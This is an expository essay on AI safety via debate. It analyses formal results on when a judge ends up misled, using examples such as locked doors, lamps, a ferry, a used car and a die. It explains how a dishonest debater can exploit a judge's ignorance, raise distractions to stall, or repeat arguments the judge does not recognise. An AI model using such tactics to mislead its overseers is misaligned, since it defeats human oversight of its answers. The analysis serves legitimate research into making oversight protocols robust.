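A single additional feature can undo the result (Proposition 10). If the question depends on N + 1 features, the debate error in the worst world can be 1, the largest possible. For some questions, the error averages ½ over all worlds. The debaters have 2N turns between them, at least one for each of the N + 1 features, but the debater who benefits from the judge's ignorance will not use any turns to reduce it.

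Some questions that depend on many features are less fragile than this. Suppose that the first feature can change the answer by at most ½, the second by at most ¼, the third by at most ⅛, and so on. Once a debater has revealed the first ten, the rest together can change the answer by less than a thousandth. Kovařík and Carey prove a similar bound for debates in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. Under their formula, a hundred arguments per side keep the error below a thousandth. They also examine questions in which the features are independent evidence about an unknown fact.

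### Three kinds of question that feature debate gets wrong

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of hard question. Examples with one or two arguments per side are enough to show how debate goes wrong on each.

Suppose the question is a conjunction, such as whether both doors of a house are locked. The judge thinks each door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, independently of the other, and each debater can make one argument. In fact, both doors are locked. The honest debater shows that the front door is locked, and the opponent mentions the colour of the roof. The judge ends up only 50% confident that both are locked, because the back door is still as likely to be unlocked as locked.

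If either door had been unlocked, a single argument would have settled the question. The debate is biased against the side that has to establish several things at once. It still does well overall in this example, because the judge reaches the right answer in three of the four possible worlds and is off by ½ in the other, for an average error of ⅛.

The error in that one world grows if locked doors are rare. If each door is locked only 1% of the time, the judge who has seen one locked door still gives "yes" a probability of 1%, and the error is 0.99. Kovařík and Carey raise the error to exactly 1 by using features that can take any value from 0 to 1 and the question of whether N + 1 of them all equal exactly 1. The judge gives each feature zero probability of equaling exactly 1, so believes the answer is "no" until the last feature is revealed. But these errors occur only in worlds the judge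 had good reason to think very unlikely. If 1% of doors are locked, both are locked in one world out of 10,000.

A sceptical judge would avoid this mistake, because an opponent who talks about the roof evidently has no unlocked door to show.

An exclusive-or is true when an odd number of its parts are true. Suppose two lamps are each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether exactly one is on. The hall lamp is on and the kitchen lamp is off, so the true answer is 1. Each debater again has one argument.

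The honest debater answers 1 and shows that the hall lamp is on. One lamp alone gives the judge no information, just as one coin gave none in the example of the two tossed coins. The opponent, who answered ½, reveals something irrelevant. The judge's final belief is ½, which exactly matches the opponent's answer, so the honest debater loses by ½.

The same happens in all four possible worlds, so the average error is ½, as in Proposition 10. Telling the truth is a losing strategy in this debate. But the judge also started at ½, so the debate has neither informed nor misled the judge. Kovařík and Carey measure error by distance from the truth, which gives an honest "I don't know" an error of ½.

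Exclusive-or questions do more harm when the judge has strong expectations. Suppose there are three lamps, each on only 1% of the time, and the question is whether an odd number are on. In fact all three are. The judge starts with a belief of about 3%. Each newly revealed lamp then reverses the judge's opinion:

| Lamps revealed to be on | Judge's belief that an odd number are on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
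| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 100% |

After each surprise, the judge is confident that no more will come. If each debater has one argument, the last speaker decides the outcome and can bring the judge's belief to 98% if they want it high, or 3% if they want it low. By Lemma 8, every answer from 3% to 98% is optimal, although the true answer is 100%.

Again, this is a one-in-a-million world, and a judge who sees it should be surprised repeatedly. But the problem becomes common if the judge's expectations are wrong. For example, if lamps are usually on but the judge believes they are usually off, debates about them will routinely swing back and forth like this.

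**Distractions.** The third kind of question lets a dishonest debater raise a problem that is harmless but takes time to explain. Suppose the question is whether a ferry will sail tomorrow. It sails if it is on the timetable, unless the crew are on strike and there is no replacement crew. The judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the ferry is on the timetable, a 1% chance of a strike and a 1% chance of a replacement crew. In fact, the ferry is on the timetable, the crew are on strike, and a replacement crew is ready, so the true answer is "yes".

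Without the strike, the honest debater could settle the matter by showing the timetable. With the strike, showing the timetable first raises the judge's belief to 99%, but it drops to 1% when the opponent reveals the strike. The honest debater does better by using their one argument on the replacement crew, before or after the opponent mentions the strike. The judge then ends at 50%, unsure only about the timetable. The strike doesn't affect whether the ferry sails, but dealing with it uses up the honest debater's only argument.

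With two arguments, the honest debater could show both the timetable and the replacement crew, and would win. Each further problem the dishonest debater raises requires another argument from the honest one. The dishonest debater gains more from a problem that takes several facts to explain away. If the judge would accept the replacement crew only after seeing five separate certificates, the honest debater would need five arguments to answer one. Kovařík and Carey describe the dishonest debater as stalling until the judge "runs out of patience" and falls back on a first impression.

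### The advantage of speaking last

The lamps suggest testing whether a debate's outcome depends heavily on who speaks last. If it does, the debate can't be tracking the truth closely, since the truth doesn't depend on speaking order. Kovařík and Carey's Corollary 11 shows that if both debaters give optimal answers, the last speaker gains exactly the distance between the two answers, |a₁ − a₂|, which can be as large as H − L.

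The gap also sets a minimum for the worst possible error, because the true answer can't be close to both L and H if they are far apart. The worst possible error is smallest when the true answer is halfway between them, at (L + H)/2, and even then it is half the gap. For the three lamps, the gap is 95 points, so the error could be at least 47 points whatever the true answer was.

The digit experiment shows a similar pattern. With six pixels and a liar who hadn't committed to a digit, the honest debater won 67.4% of the time when speaking first and 81.5% when speaking second, according to Irving and colleagues. When both debaters had named their digits, the figures were 87.4% and 90.4%. With four pixels, the gap between speaking first and second was 17 points without commitment and 3 points with it. For both pixel counts, speaking order mattered much more in the less accurate format. This is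 consistent with the corollary, although the corollary doesn't strictly apply because the digit judge was a neural network and not an ideal calculator.

A small last-speaker advantage is poor evidence that a debate has worked, even though a large one is evidence that it has failed. In the examples of the two doors, the two lamps and the ferry, L and H are both 50%, so the order of speaking makes no difference, yet the error is ½. The test can also miss a wide gap if both debaters give the same answer, because neither then gains anything by speaking last.

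### What changes when debaters can make larger claims

In feature debate, a debater can show only one fact at a time, such as that a particular door is locked. They can't claim that all the doors are locked and invite the opponent to find an exception. Kovařík and Carey recognised this as an important limitation and considered allowing larger claims an especially promising extension.

Irving and colleagues had already tried out such claims informally, in a game with human debaters and a human judge. Only the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog. They could say anything, true or false, but each could reveal only one pixel. Irving and colleagues found that the honest player tended to win.

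In their example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle marks the cat's green eye. Bob, who claims that the animal is a dog, has to call it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each of Bob's lies commits him to further claims about the picture, until they are disputing a single pixel. The limit of one pixel hardly matters, because a debater can state the colour of any other pixel. If the opponent doesn't use their own pixel to refute the statement, Irving and colleagues treat that as an admission that it is true.

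A conjunction is easy to judge when debaters can make claims about more than one fact. A debater who denies that a thousand doors are all locked must say which one is open, and the judge checks that door. For an exclusive-or over a thousand lamps, the halving method from the prime-counting example narrows the dispute to one lamp in about ten steps. In the ferry example, the honest debater can claim that every problem has a remedy, and then needs to defend only the one remedy the opponent disputes.

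*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reading the judge saves when a debate is limited to a single checkable fact. In its model, one debater writes out a complete calculation. The other names one step they say is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

For an exclusive-or over 1,024 lamps, Alice combines the lamps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 1,023 steps. Bob needs 10 bits to say which step is wrong. The judge reads those 10 bits, Alice's result for that step and the two values she combined to get it, for a total of 13 bits. A feature debate could require one side to reveal all 1,024 lamps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that 13 bits is close to the minimum. If a question depends on all n of its inputs, the judge has to inspect at least log₂ n bits, which is 10 here. More generally,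 they show that any question a debate can settle efficiently can be settled with a number of bits that grows as the logarithm of n.

This saving depends on Bob knowing which step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited abilities, and Kovařík and Carey assume debaters who see the whole world. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers an opponent who may have to search for the error. In its main example, a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds of them, or 66, do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of those by checking one of her 66 papers at random, and a few more tries will very probably expose her.

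If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, one mistaken paper is enough to overturn it, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that a single error would overturn her case. The same problem arises if Alice claims that a thousand doors are all locked and defends the claim door by door. One unlocked door makes it false, and Bob may have to try them all if he doesn't know which one is unlocked.

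## What independent evidence guarantees: the 2019 result

In the lamp and ferry examples, a fact's effect on the judge depends on what the judge has already heard. Kovařík and Carey also studied feature debates in which this never happens, because every feature is independent evidence about the same unknown fact. They proved that in these debates speaking order makes no difference and each debater has exactly one optimal answer. This answer isn't always true, and in a short debate it can be badly wrong.

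### A judge who only has to add

Let X be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. The features w₁, w₂, w₃, … are evidence about X and are conditionally independent given X. X isn't one of the features, so even debaters who see every feature may not know X for certain. They debate how likely X = 1 is, given all the features.

Suppose a buyer is looking at a used car. The claim is that it will run for three years without a major repair, and the buyer starts out thinking this is as likely as not. Alice argues that it will, and Bob argues that it won't. Eight facts bear on the question:

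| Fact about the car | Likelihood ratio | Evidence weight in decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Full service history | 4 | +6.0 |
| Good result in an engine test | 3 | +4.8 |
| Low mileage | 2 | +3.0 |
| Model with a good repair record | 1.5 | +1.8 |
| Always kept in a garage | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Rust on the chassis | 1/5 | −7.0 |
| Oil leak | 1/2 | −3.0 |
| Worn clutch | 1/1.3 | −1.1 |

An owner who keeps a car in a garage may also be more careful about servicing it, but the example ignores any such connection.

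Each fact multiplies the judge's odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the same as adding its weight to the log-odds. If ev(i) is the weight of feature i, then after hearing features i₁ to iₙ the judge has log-odds of

prior log-odds + ev(i₁) + ev(i₂) + … + ev(iₙ)

When the evidence is independent, the rust counts 7 decibans against the car no matter when Bob mentions it or what Alice has said. If the evidence were dependent, a debater could change the value of an opponent's next fact by choosing what to reveal first.

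### Why speaking order stops mattering

Since the weights are fixed, Kovařík and Carey can sort the features into arguments for the claim (pros), arguments against it (cons), and irrelevant arguments, which have zero weight. This example has five pros, three cons, and an unlimited supply of irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the car. Alice wants the judge's final belief to be high, so she chooses from the pros, while Bob chooses from the cons. Either can use irrelevant facts after running out of their own arguments.

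If each side can make N arguments, it does best by using its N strongest. Let U be the total weight of the N strongest pros, and let D be the total weight of the N strongest cons, written as a positive number. If a side has fewer than N arguments available, its total covers all of them.

Alice can follow a simple plan, which is always to reveal the strongest pro the judge hasn't yet heard. After N turns, the judge has heard at least the N strongest pros. Bob has had only N turns in which to reveal cons, so the cons add up to at most D. Alice can therefore guarantee that the judge's final log-odds are at least

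prior log-odds + U − D

Bob can guarantee that the final log-odds are at most this value by always revealing the strongest remaining con. Both guarantees hold whoever speaks first, so under perfect play the final log-odds must equal this value in either order. Bob can't weaken Alice's case by mentioning the service history before she does, because it helps her just as much when he mentions it, and she still has her own turn to use.

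The beliefs L and H, which in general depend on who speaks last, are therefore equal. By Lemma 8, the optimal answers are exactly those from L to H, so there is only one. Kovařík and Carey state this result as Corollary 12. In the only equilibrium, both debaters give the probability that corresponds to the formula above. In the three-lamp example, by contrast, every answer from 3% to 98% was optimal.

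The corollary assumes that no argument has infinite weight and that each side has a strongest set of N arguments. The second condition could fail if a side had infinitely many arguments weighing 1, 1.5, 1.75 decibans and so on, approaching 2, because there would always be a stronger set than the one it chose. Both conditions hold when there are finitely many relevant facts and none of them is conclusive.

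For the car, the formula gives these results:

| Arguments per side | Pros heard multiply the odds by | Cons heard divide the odds by | Judge's odds | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.20 | 55% |
| 3 | 24 | 13 | 1.85 | 65% |
| 4 | 36 | 13 | 2.77 | 73% |
| 5 | 43.2 | 13 | 3.32 | 77% |

After three rounds Bob has run out of cons and can only mention irrelevant facts. After five, the judge has heard everything that matters.

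Proposition 9, the general result for feature debates, would require eight arguments per side here, one for each relevant feature. It requires this many because one debater may have to reveal every relevant feature alone, if the opponent prefers to keep the judge ignorant. When evidence is independent, every relevant fact helps one debater, who therefore has a reason to reveal it. The debate then needs only as many rounds as there are pros or cons, whichever number is larger.

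### One strong con against many modest pros

If each side has only one argument, the rust outweighs the service history and the judge thinks the car will probably need a major repair. With two arguments each, the judge thinks it probably won't. All eight facts together favour the car by more than 3 to 1.

Alice and Bob both know all eight facts, so they know that the evidence supports 77%. But their optimal answer in a one-round debate is 44%. If Alice honestly answers 77% and Bob answers 44%, the judge's final belief matches Bob's answer, and Alice loses by 32 points, which is exactly the debate error.

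The error can be much larger. Suppose a claim has a hundred pros, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a single con that divides the odds by 20. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together favours the claim by about 4 million to 1. But after one argument from each side, the judge gives the claim a probability of only 6%. The con side has nothing to add after that, yet the judge is still slightly below 50% after sixteen rounds, because sixteen pros multiply the odds by only 18.5.

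### Measuring the evidence left unheard

If the judge could hear every feature, the log-odds would be the prior log-odds, plus the weight of all the pros, minus the weight of all the cons. The debate includes only the N strongest on each side. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the prior and everything the judge has heard, and leaves Kovařík and Carey's formula for the error in log-odds:

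true log-odds − judge's log-odds = weight of remaining pros − weight of remaining cons

Written as factors in the odds instead of logarithms, the remaining evidence about the car is:

| Arguments per side | Remaining pros would multiply the odds by | Remaining cons would divide the odds by | Judge's odds are too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.77 |
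| 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the difference between the two remainders counts, so a debate can leave out a great deal of evidence and still give the right answer if the missing pros and cons balance. Extra rounds can therefore make a debate less accurate. Suppose there are two pros, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and three cons, which divide the odds by 4, 2 and 2. All the evidence together leaves the odds even. A one-round debate also ends at even odds, so it is right. A two-round debate ends at 16 to 8, or 67%, and a third round returns the judge to 50%.

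Since the two remainders offset each other, the error is never greater than the larger of them. How fast it shrinks depends on how quickly the arguments' weights decrease. If each of a debater's arguments weighs half as much as the one before, all the unsaid arguments together weigh no more than the last one made, and a few rounds will bring the judge close to the truth. But if each side has a hundred arguments of equal weight, 95% of the evidence is still missing after five rounds.

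Kovařík and Carey conclude that debates with independent evidence approximately favour the truth long before the debaters have made every argument. Their formula supports this when a few arguments account for most of the total weight. But it gives no general limit on how long a debate must be, and in the example with a hundred pros, the debate favours the wrong side for sixteen rounds.

The same error in log-odds also changes the judge's belief more on some questions than on others. After two rounds, the judge's odds on the car are too low by a factor of 2.77, which makes the judge's belief 22 percentage points too low. If the judge's odds were 100 to 1 and the true odds 277 to 1, the same factor would make the belief 99.0% instead of 99.6%.

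Unlike missing evidence, a mistaken prior causes an error that further arguments don't reduce. Suppose only one car in four lasts three years without a major repair, so the buyer should have started from odds of 1 to 3 instead of even odds. This mistake alone makes the judge's odds too high by a factor of three throughout the debate. After hearing all eight facts, the judge arrives at 77%, when the correct answer is 53%.

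### What the true answer means

The true answer in this model is the belief that all the evidence would justify. For the car, that is a 77% chance that it won't need a major repair. Among cars whose evidence justifies this same belief, 23% will need one. A debate that ends at 77% has zero error by Kovařík and Carey's measure, even if the car is one of that 23%.

In questions about doors and lamps, the features determine the answer, so a judge who knows which doors are locked has no uncertainty left. Evidence about a car's future only changes the odds, so Good's warning about the spread of evidence weights still applies there.

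The debaters' rewards don't depend on what actually happens to the car either, because nobody waits three years to find out. At best, then, a debate with independent evidence leads the judge to the same opinion as someone who has read the entire file.

### Stopping early and bounding the error

Kovařík and Carey derive two practical results from the additive model. Both results assume that each debater presents their strongest arguments first. Corollary 12 gives the debaters no reason to do so, because the judge's final belief depends only on which arguments they make, not on their order.

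Once the arguments come in order of strength, each debater's latest argument limits how strong their remaining ones can be. Suppose Alice and Bob may make five arguments each. Alice has answered that the car will certainly last, and Bob that it certainly won't, so the winner depends on which side of 50% the judge ends up. After three rounds, the judge's odds that the car will last are 1.85. Bob's last con, the clutch, divided the odds by 1.3. His two remaining arguments can't be stronger than that, so they can divide the odds by at most 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69, which would leave odds of 1.09, still in Alice's favour. The judge can therefore declare her the winner without hearing the last two rounds.

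In general, the judge multiplies the weight of the losing debater's latest argument by the number of rounds left. If a shift of that size couldn't move the judge's belief past the midpoint between the two answers, the rest of the debate can't change the winner.

A debater who knows about this rule has a reason to begin with their strongest arguments. The judge will then never underestimate what they have left, so the rule can't deprive them of a win. If Bob opened with the clutch and saved the rust for later, the odds would be about 3.1 after the first round. Four more arguments as weak as the clutch couldn't bring them down to even, so the judge would stop the five-round debate there, without hearing about the rust.

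The other result bounds the debate error. If the judge knows that at most K features matter, at most K − 2N of them remain after N rounds. None of these weighs more than the last argument its side made. In the worst case, all of them favour the same debater. The true log-odds are therefore within

(K − 2N) × s

of the judge's log-odds, where s is the weight of the stronger of the two debaters' final arguments.

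For the car, K is 8. After two rounds, four features remain, and the stronger of the latest arguments is the engine test, with a likelihood ratio of 3. Under the bound, the judge's odds could be off by a factor of up to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 in either direction. With a belief of 55%, the judge can conclude only that the true answer lies between about 1.5% and 99%. The actual factor is about 2.8. The bound is loose because it allows for four more pros as strong as the engine test, but the debaters have only three weaker pros and one con left.

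The judge can do somewhat better by treating the two sides separately. Bob's second con divided the odds by only 2, so four more cons could divide them by at most 16, and the true answer must be at least 7%. After three rounds, the same method narrows the range to 52–88%, so the judge knows that the evidence as a whole favours the car, but not by how much.

The formula assumes that all 2N arguments reveal relevant features, so it needs a small correction when a debater runs out of relevant features to reveal. After four rounds it gives 8 − 8 = 0, which would mean that the judge's belief was exactly right. But Bob has used his fourth turn on the colour of the car, and the judge hasn't heard about the garage, so the odds are still too low by a factor of 1.2. The judge should instead subtract only the number of relevant features revealed.

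A bound of this kind also depends on knowing K. An inspector with a fixed checklist may know it, but someone deciding on immigration policy, another of Kovařík and Carey's example debate topics, can't say in advance how many considerations matter.

### When both sides have endless evidence

Kovařík and Carey's formula for the error applies only if the total weight of evidence is infinite for at most one side. If both totals are finite, the weight of the remaining evidence shrinks towards zero as the debate gets longer, and the judge's belief approaches the true answer. If only the pros have infinite total weight, the true answer is 100%. The error in log-odds is then infinite after any finite number of rounds, but the judge's probability still approaches 100%. If both totals are infinite, the error is undefined because the formula subtracts infinity from infinity.

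This looks like a technicality, but an example from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suggests otherwise. They study how to estimate mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof, and they ask whether two competing debaters would bring an estimate closer to the truth. In their example, the debaters argue about the value of an infinite sum:

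f(1)/1^s + f(2)/2^s + f(3)/3^s + …

Each f(x) is +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and s is a fixed number between ½ and 1. Each argument reveals one term. The judge counts every unrevealed term as zero, its average value (2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0).

The full sum is finite. The average of f(x)² is 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, so the variance of the sum is

2 × (1/1^(2s) + 1/2^(2s) + 1/3^(2s) + …)

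This is finite because 2s is greater than 1. A standard theorem in probability then guarantees that, with probability 1, the judge gets a finite total when adding the terms in order.

The debaters don't take them in order. Alice wants a high estimate, so she reveals the positive terms, beginning with the largest. About one term in three is positive, so her k-th argument comes from around position 3k in the list and adds 2/(3k)^s. Bob reveals the negative terms. Two terms in three are negative, so his k-th argument comes from around position 3k/2 and subtracts 1/(3k/2)^s, which equals 2^s/(3k)^s. Between them, they change the estimate in round k by about

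(2 − 2^s) / (3k)^s

This is always positive because each of Alice's terms starts out twice as large as Bob's. Bob's terms come from earlier in the list, where the divisors are smaller, but that multiplies their value by only 2^s, which is less than 2.

Over the whole debate, Alice's advantage adds up to a constant multiple of 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which grows without limit when s is less than 1. The estimate therefore goes to infinity, although the sum being estimated is finite. If s is 0.6, that sum has a standard deviation of about 3.3 around zero, but the estimate reaches roughly 3.5 after 100 rounds, 9 after 1,000 and 24 after 10,000.

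Christiano and colleagues' terms are only parts of a sum, but a small adjustment turns them into evidence about a fact for the additive judge. The first term is left out because ε, which stands for 1/x^s, is too large there. Each remaining feature x is a pro with probability (1 + ε)/3 if the claim is true and (1 − ε)/3 if it is false, and is otherwise a con. Measured in natural logarithms, a pro then weighs about 2ε and a con about ε, so the ratio is still two to one. The pros and the cons each have infinite total weight, but a judge who read the features in order would arrive at finite odds, which would usually favour the denial if the claim were false. The debate instead drives the judge towards certainty that the claim is true, whether or not it is.

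Corollary 12 holds throughout this debate. For any number of rounds, there is one optimal answer and speaking order makes no difference. Checking for a last-speaker advantage would therefore reveal nothing wrong, even though the optimal answer moves towards 100% as the debate gets longer.

### Long debates that end

Real debates are finite, but the same thing can happen in them for as long as much of the evidence remains unheard. The sixty throws of a fair die, ten of which are sixes, provide an example. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and every other throw multiplies them by 4/5. If Alice argues for "loaded" and Bob for "fair", and the judge ignores how they choose their throws, the odds develop as follows:

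| Throws shown by each side | Judge's odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 for loaded |
| 5 | 10 to 1 for loaded |
| 10 | 110 to 1 for loaded |
| 20 | 12 to 1 for loaded |
| 32 | 1.2 to 1 for fair |
| 50 | 68 to 1 for fair |

The odds rise in each of the first ten rounds, taking the judge further from the truth. They start to fall only when Alice has no sixes left, and the judge doesn't favour "fair" until round 32. A judge who stopped after ten rounds would have no sign that the odds were about to fall.

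Christiano and colleagues estimate how large such errors can be when a single advocate selects the evidence. If ten thousand terms are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum has a standard deviation of only 100. An advocate who reveals all the positive terms and none of the negative ones can bring the estimate to about 5,000. In general, the error can exceed the typical size of the sum by a factor comparable to the square root of the number of terms. The estimate may not stabilize until the judge has heard a large fraction of the terms, and by then the debate has saved the judge little work.

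An opponent would solve the problem in this case, since the negative terms are as numerous and as large as the positive ones. In the debate over the infinite sum, and for a while in the debate about the die, the opponent loses because one side's evidence comes in larger pieces.

An estimate can keep swinging even when the quantity has fixed limits, as a probability does. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a similar infinite sum is cut off at −1 and 1. If someone reveals terms that add up to less than −100, the unrevealed terms, with a standard deviation of about 1.9, have almost no chance of making up for them, so the estimate falls to nearly −1. Someone else can then reveal enough positive terms to bring the total above 100 and the estimate to nearly 1. Neither kind of term ever runs out, so the estimate can swing back and forth forever. Christiano and colleagues add that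 a variant of the example would make a debate between two opponents oscillate in the same way.

Christiano and colleagues think these problems are probably confined to badly behaved quantities. They suspect that some condition on the total size of the terms, ignoring their signs, would rule them out, but they don't know how to state it for quantities in general. For the additive judge, the condition is that the pros and the cons each have finite total weight. A long enough debate will then approach the true answer, but the condition doesn't determine how long the debate must be.

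They also conclude that a judge who hears from interested parties must consider how those parties chose their arguments, as the sceptical buyers in Milgrom's model do. In the debate about the die, a sceptical judge who knows there were sixty throws reaches the correct odds in round 11, when Alice has no more sixes to show, while a judge who only adds up the evidence needs all fifty rounds.

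## How real arguments depend on one another

The theorem about independent evidence does not establish which real debates have evidence of this kind, a question Kovařík and Carey listed among their topics for future work. They named two favourable cases, choosing a car and reading questionnaires that unconnected people filled in, but gave no way of recognising others.

As a rough test, two arguments are conditionally independent if someone who already knew whether the claim was true could learn nothing about one from the other. Two guests' complaints that a hotel is noisy pass this test if the guests stayed in different months, but not if both stayed on the night of the same wedding. Answers to a leading question on a questionnaire also fail, because the question pushes all the respondents the same way even if they have never met.

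The arguments about the car are less independent, since a careful owner may both keep up the servicing and use a garage. Many other arguments are even less independent, and the effect on the judge's sum depends on how they are related.

### Saying the same thing twice

After two rounds of the debate about the car, the judge had heard about the service history, the engine test, the rust and the oil leak. The first two multiply the odds by 4 and 3, and the last two divide them by 5 and 2. But if the engine test is one of the entries in the service history, Alice has made the same argument twice. The factor of 4 already includes the test, so the test has zero weight once the judge has heard about the history.

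| How the judge counts | Pros multiply the odds by | Cons divide the odds by | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pros | 4 × 3 = 12 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 55% |
| One pro, stated twice | 4 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 29% |

This mistake, called correlation neglect, is enough to change the verdict.

In feature debate, nobody may reveal the same feature twice. This rule is harder to apply to a debate in ordinary language. Kovařík and Carey note that a program can block an exact repetition, but only the judge can recognise a rephrased point.

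If the judge never recognises a repeated argument, each side does best to repeat its strongest one. Alice talks about the service history five times and Bob talks about the rust five times, which multiplies the odds by (4/5)⁵, or 0.33. The judge ends at 25%, although all the evidence together supports 77%. Further rounds only make the judge more confident in the result of the first round.

### Witnesses who make the same mistakes

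Arguments can also overlap in part. The two witnesses to the traffic light were each right 90% of the time, and because their mistakes had no common cause, two reports of "red" multiplied the odds by 81. Let κ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the witnesses are always right or wrong together. If each is wrong with probability e, then

P(both wrong) = e² + κe(1 − e)

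P(both right) = (1 − e)² + κe(1 − e)

Two reports of "red" multiply the odds by the second probability divided by the first. With e at 10% and even prior odds, this gives:

| Correlation κ between errors | Two matching reports multiply the odds by | Judge's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 26 | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 94.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 90.0% |

A correlation of only 0.1, which would be hard to notice, removes almost half of the combined factor.

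The gap widens with more witnesses. Suppose that half of each witness's mistakes come from a low sun that makes the light look the wrong colour to everyone. If five witnesses say "red", a judge who adds their weights gets odds of 59,049 to 1. The correct odds are about 14 to 1, because there is a 5% chance that the sun made the light look the wrong colour to all five.

If one of the five says "green" instead, the correct odds rise to 5,832 to 1 in favour of red. The disagreement proves that the sun didn't mislead all five, and four witnesses with separate sources of error easily outweigh one. A judge with fixed weights would count the dissenting report as a con.

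### Chains, combinations and cancelled arguments

Each of the three kinds of question that feature debate gets wrong has an everyday counterpart in which an argument's weight depends on what else the judge knows.

The conjunction corresponds to a chain in which every step is needed. Suppose an insurer must pay if the policy was in force, the damage was accidental, the item was covered and the customer filed the claim in time. The judge thinks each condition has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the others, so the probability that the insurer must pay is 1/16. Proving any one condition by itself raises this to 1/8, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1. A judge who applies that factor four times ends at 58%, although proving all four conditions makes it certain that the insurer must pay. The correct factor grows with each condition proved, from 2.1 to 2.3 to 3, and the last is infinite.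 If any one condition is disproved, the insurer doesn't have to pay, whatever is proved about the others.

The exclusive-or corresponds to facts that matter only together. Suppose a contract was signed in London on 3 March, and the person named as the signer spent that day in Madrid. Neither fact alone suggests forgery, but together they almost prove it. If the judge scores them separately, the debaters have no reason to mention either.

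Letting a debater present both facts as one argument solves this problem. Having the judge weigh the service history and the engine test as a single item would solve the problem with those two as well. But with larger bundles, the judge has to do more of the work in one step, which separate weights were supposed to avoid.

The third counterpart is an objection that cancels another argument but has no weight of its own. Suppose the mechanic's meter was broken on the day of the engine test. This fact alone has no bearing on whether the car will last. But once Alice has mentioned the test, the broken meter removes her factor of 3, and the judge's belief after two rounds should be 29% instead of 55%. A judge who assigns weights in advance gives this fact a weight of zero and stays at 55%.

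If the judge handles the objection correctly, speaking last is an advantage again. Suppose each side makes two arguments. If Bob speaks last, he can wait to see whether Alice uses the engine test or the low mileage. He answers the engine test with the meter and the low mileage with the oil leak. Either exchange, combined with the service history and the rust, leaves odds of 0.8, or a probability of 44%. If Alice speaks last, she saves the engine test for her final turn, when Bob can no longer answer it, and the judge ends at 55%. Corollary 12 no longer applies, and every answer from 44% to 55% is optimal.

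### Two deaths in one family

The best-known case of wrongly assumed independence is that of Sally Clark, a solicitor whom an English jury convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. They had died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of a cot death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. Squaring this, which treats the two deaths as independent, gave about 1 in 73 million for two.

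In 2001 the Royal Statistical Society objected that squaring the figure is valid only if cot deaths within a family are independent. Unknown genetic or environmental factors could make cot deaths more likely in some families than in others. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed test results that pointed to an infection in the second child.

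An invented example shows how much such a factor can matter. Suppose that one family in a hundred has a hidden condition, and that these families suffer half of all cot deaths. The overall rate is still 1 in 8,543. But a family that has lost one child now has an even chance of having the condition, which raises the risk for a second child to about 1 in 340. The chance of two deaths is then about 1 in 2.9 million, which is about 25 times the figure the jury heard.

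The deaths are not independent, because some innocent families have the condition and others don't, just as the unfair die could be either of two dice. The deaths are independent only once we know whether the family has the condition.

Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. Mothers very rarely murder two babies, so a jury would have to compare one rare event with another.

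### A $100,000 debate about the origin of COVID-19

Mistakes about dependence are harder to find when there is more evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024) describes a debate on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, as Saar Wilf argued, or passed naturally from animals to people (zoonosis), as Peter Miller argued. Wilf, an entrepreneur, has been developing Rootclaim, a method that uses Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence on disputed questions, since 2016.

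The debate had three sessions. According to Astral Codex Ten, each side had an hour and a half to argue in each session, and the debaters then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. The biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin replaced Wilf for the session on viral genetics. Each contestant staked $100,000, and they paid each of the two judges $5,000 for roughly a hundred hours of work. One judge, Eric Stansifer, was an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology, and the other, Will Van Treuren, had a background in immunology. Both judges decided in favour of a natural origin.

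In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blames the result partly on extreme numbers. Rootclaim had tried to present the opposing case at its strongest, so it never claimed that any piece of evidence would be extremely improbable under zoonosis, and its own arguments had only moderate likelihood ratios. Wilf says Miller's were extreme, and that judges who couldn't decide between the two sides settled on something like an average.

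If the judges split the difference between the two sides' numbers, the debater with the more extreme numbers had an advantage. Suppose one side says that some evidence favours a leak by a factor of 3, and the other says that it favours zoonosis by a factor of 10,000. A judge who settles halfway between them on the logarithmic scale will favour zoonosis by a factor of 58. The judge has then moved a long way towards the side with the larger number without learning anything about who is right.

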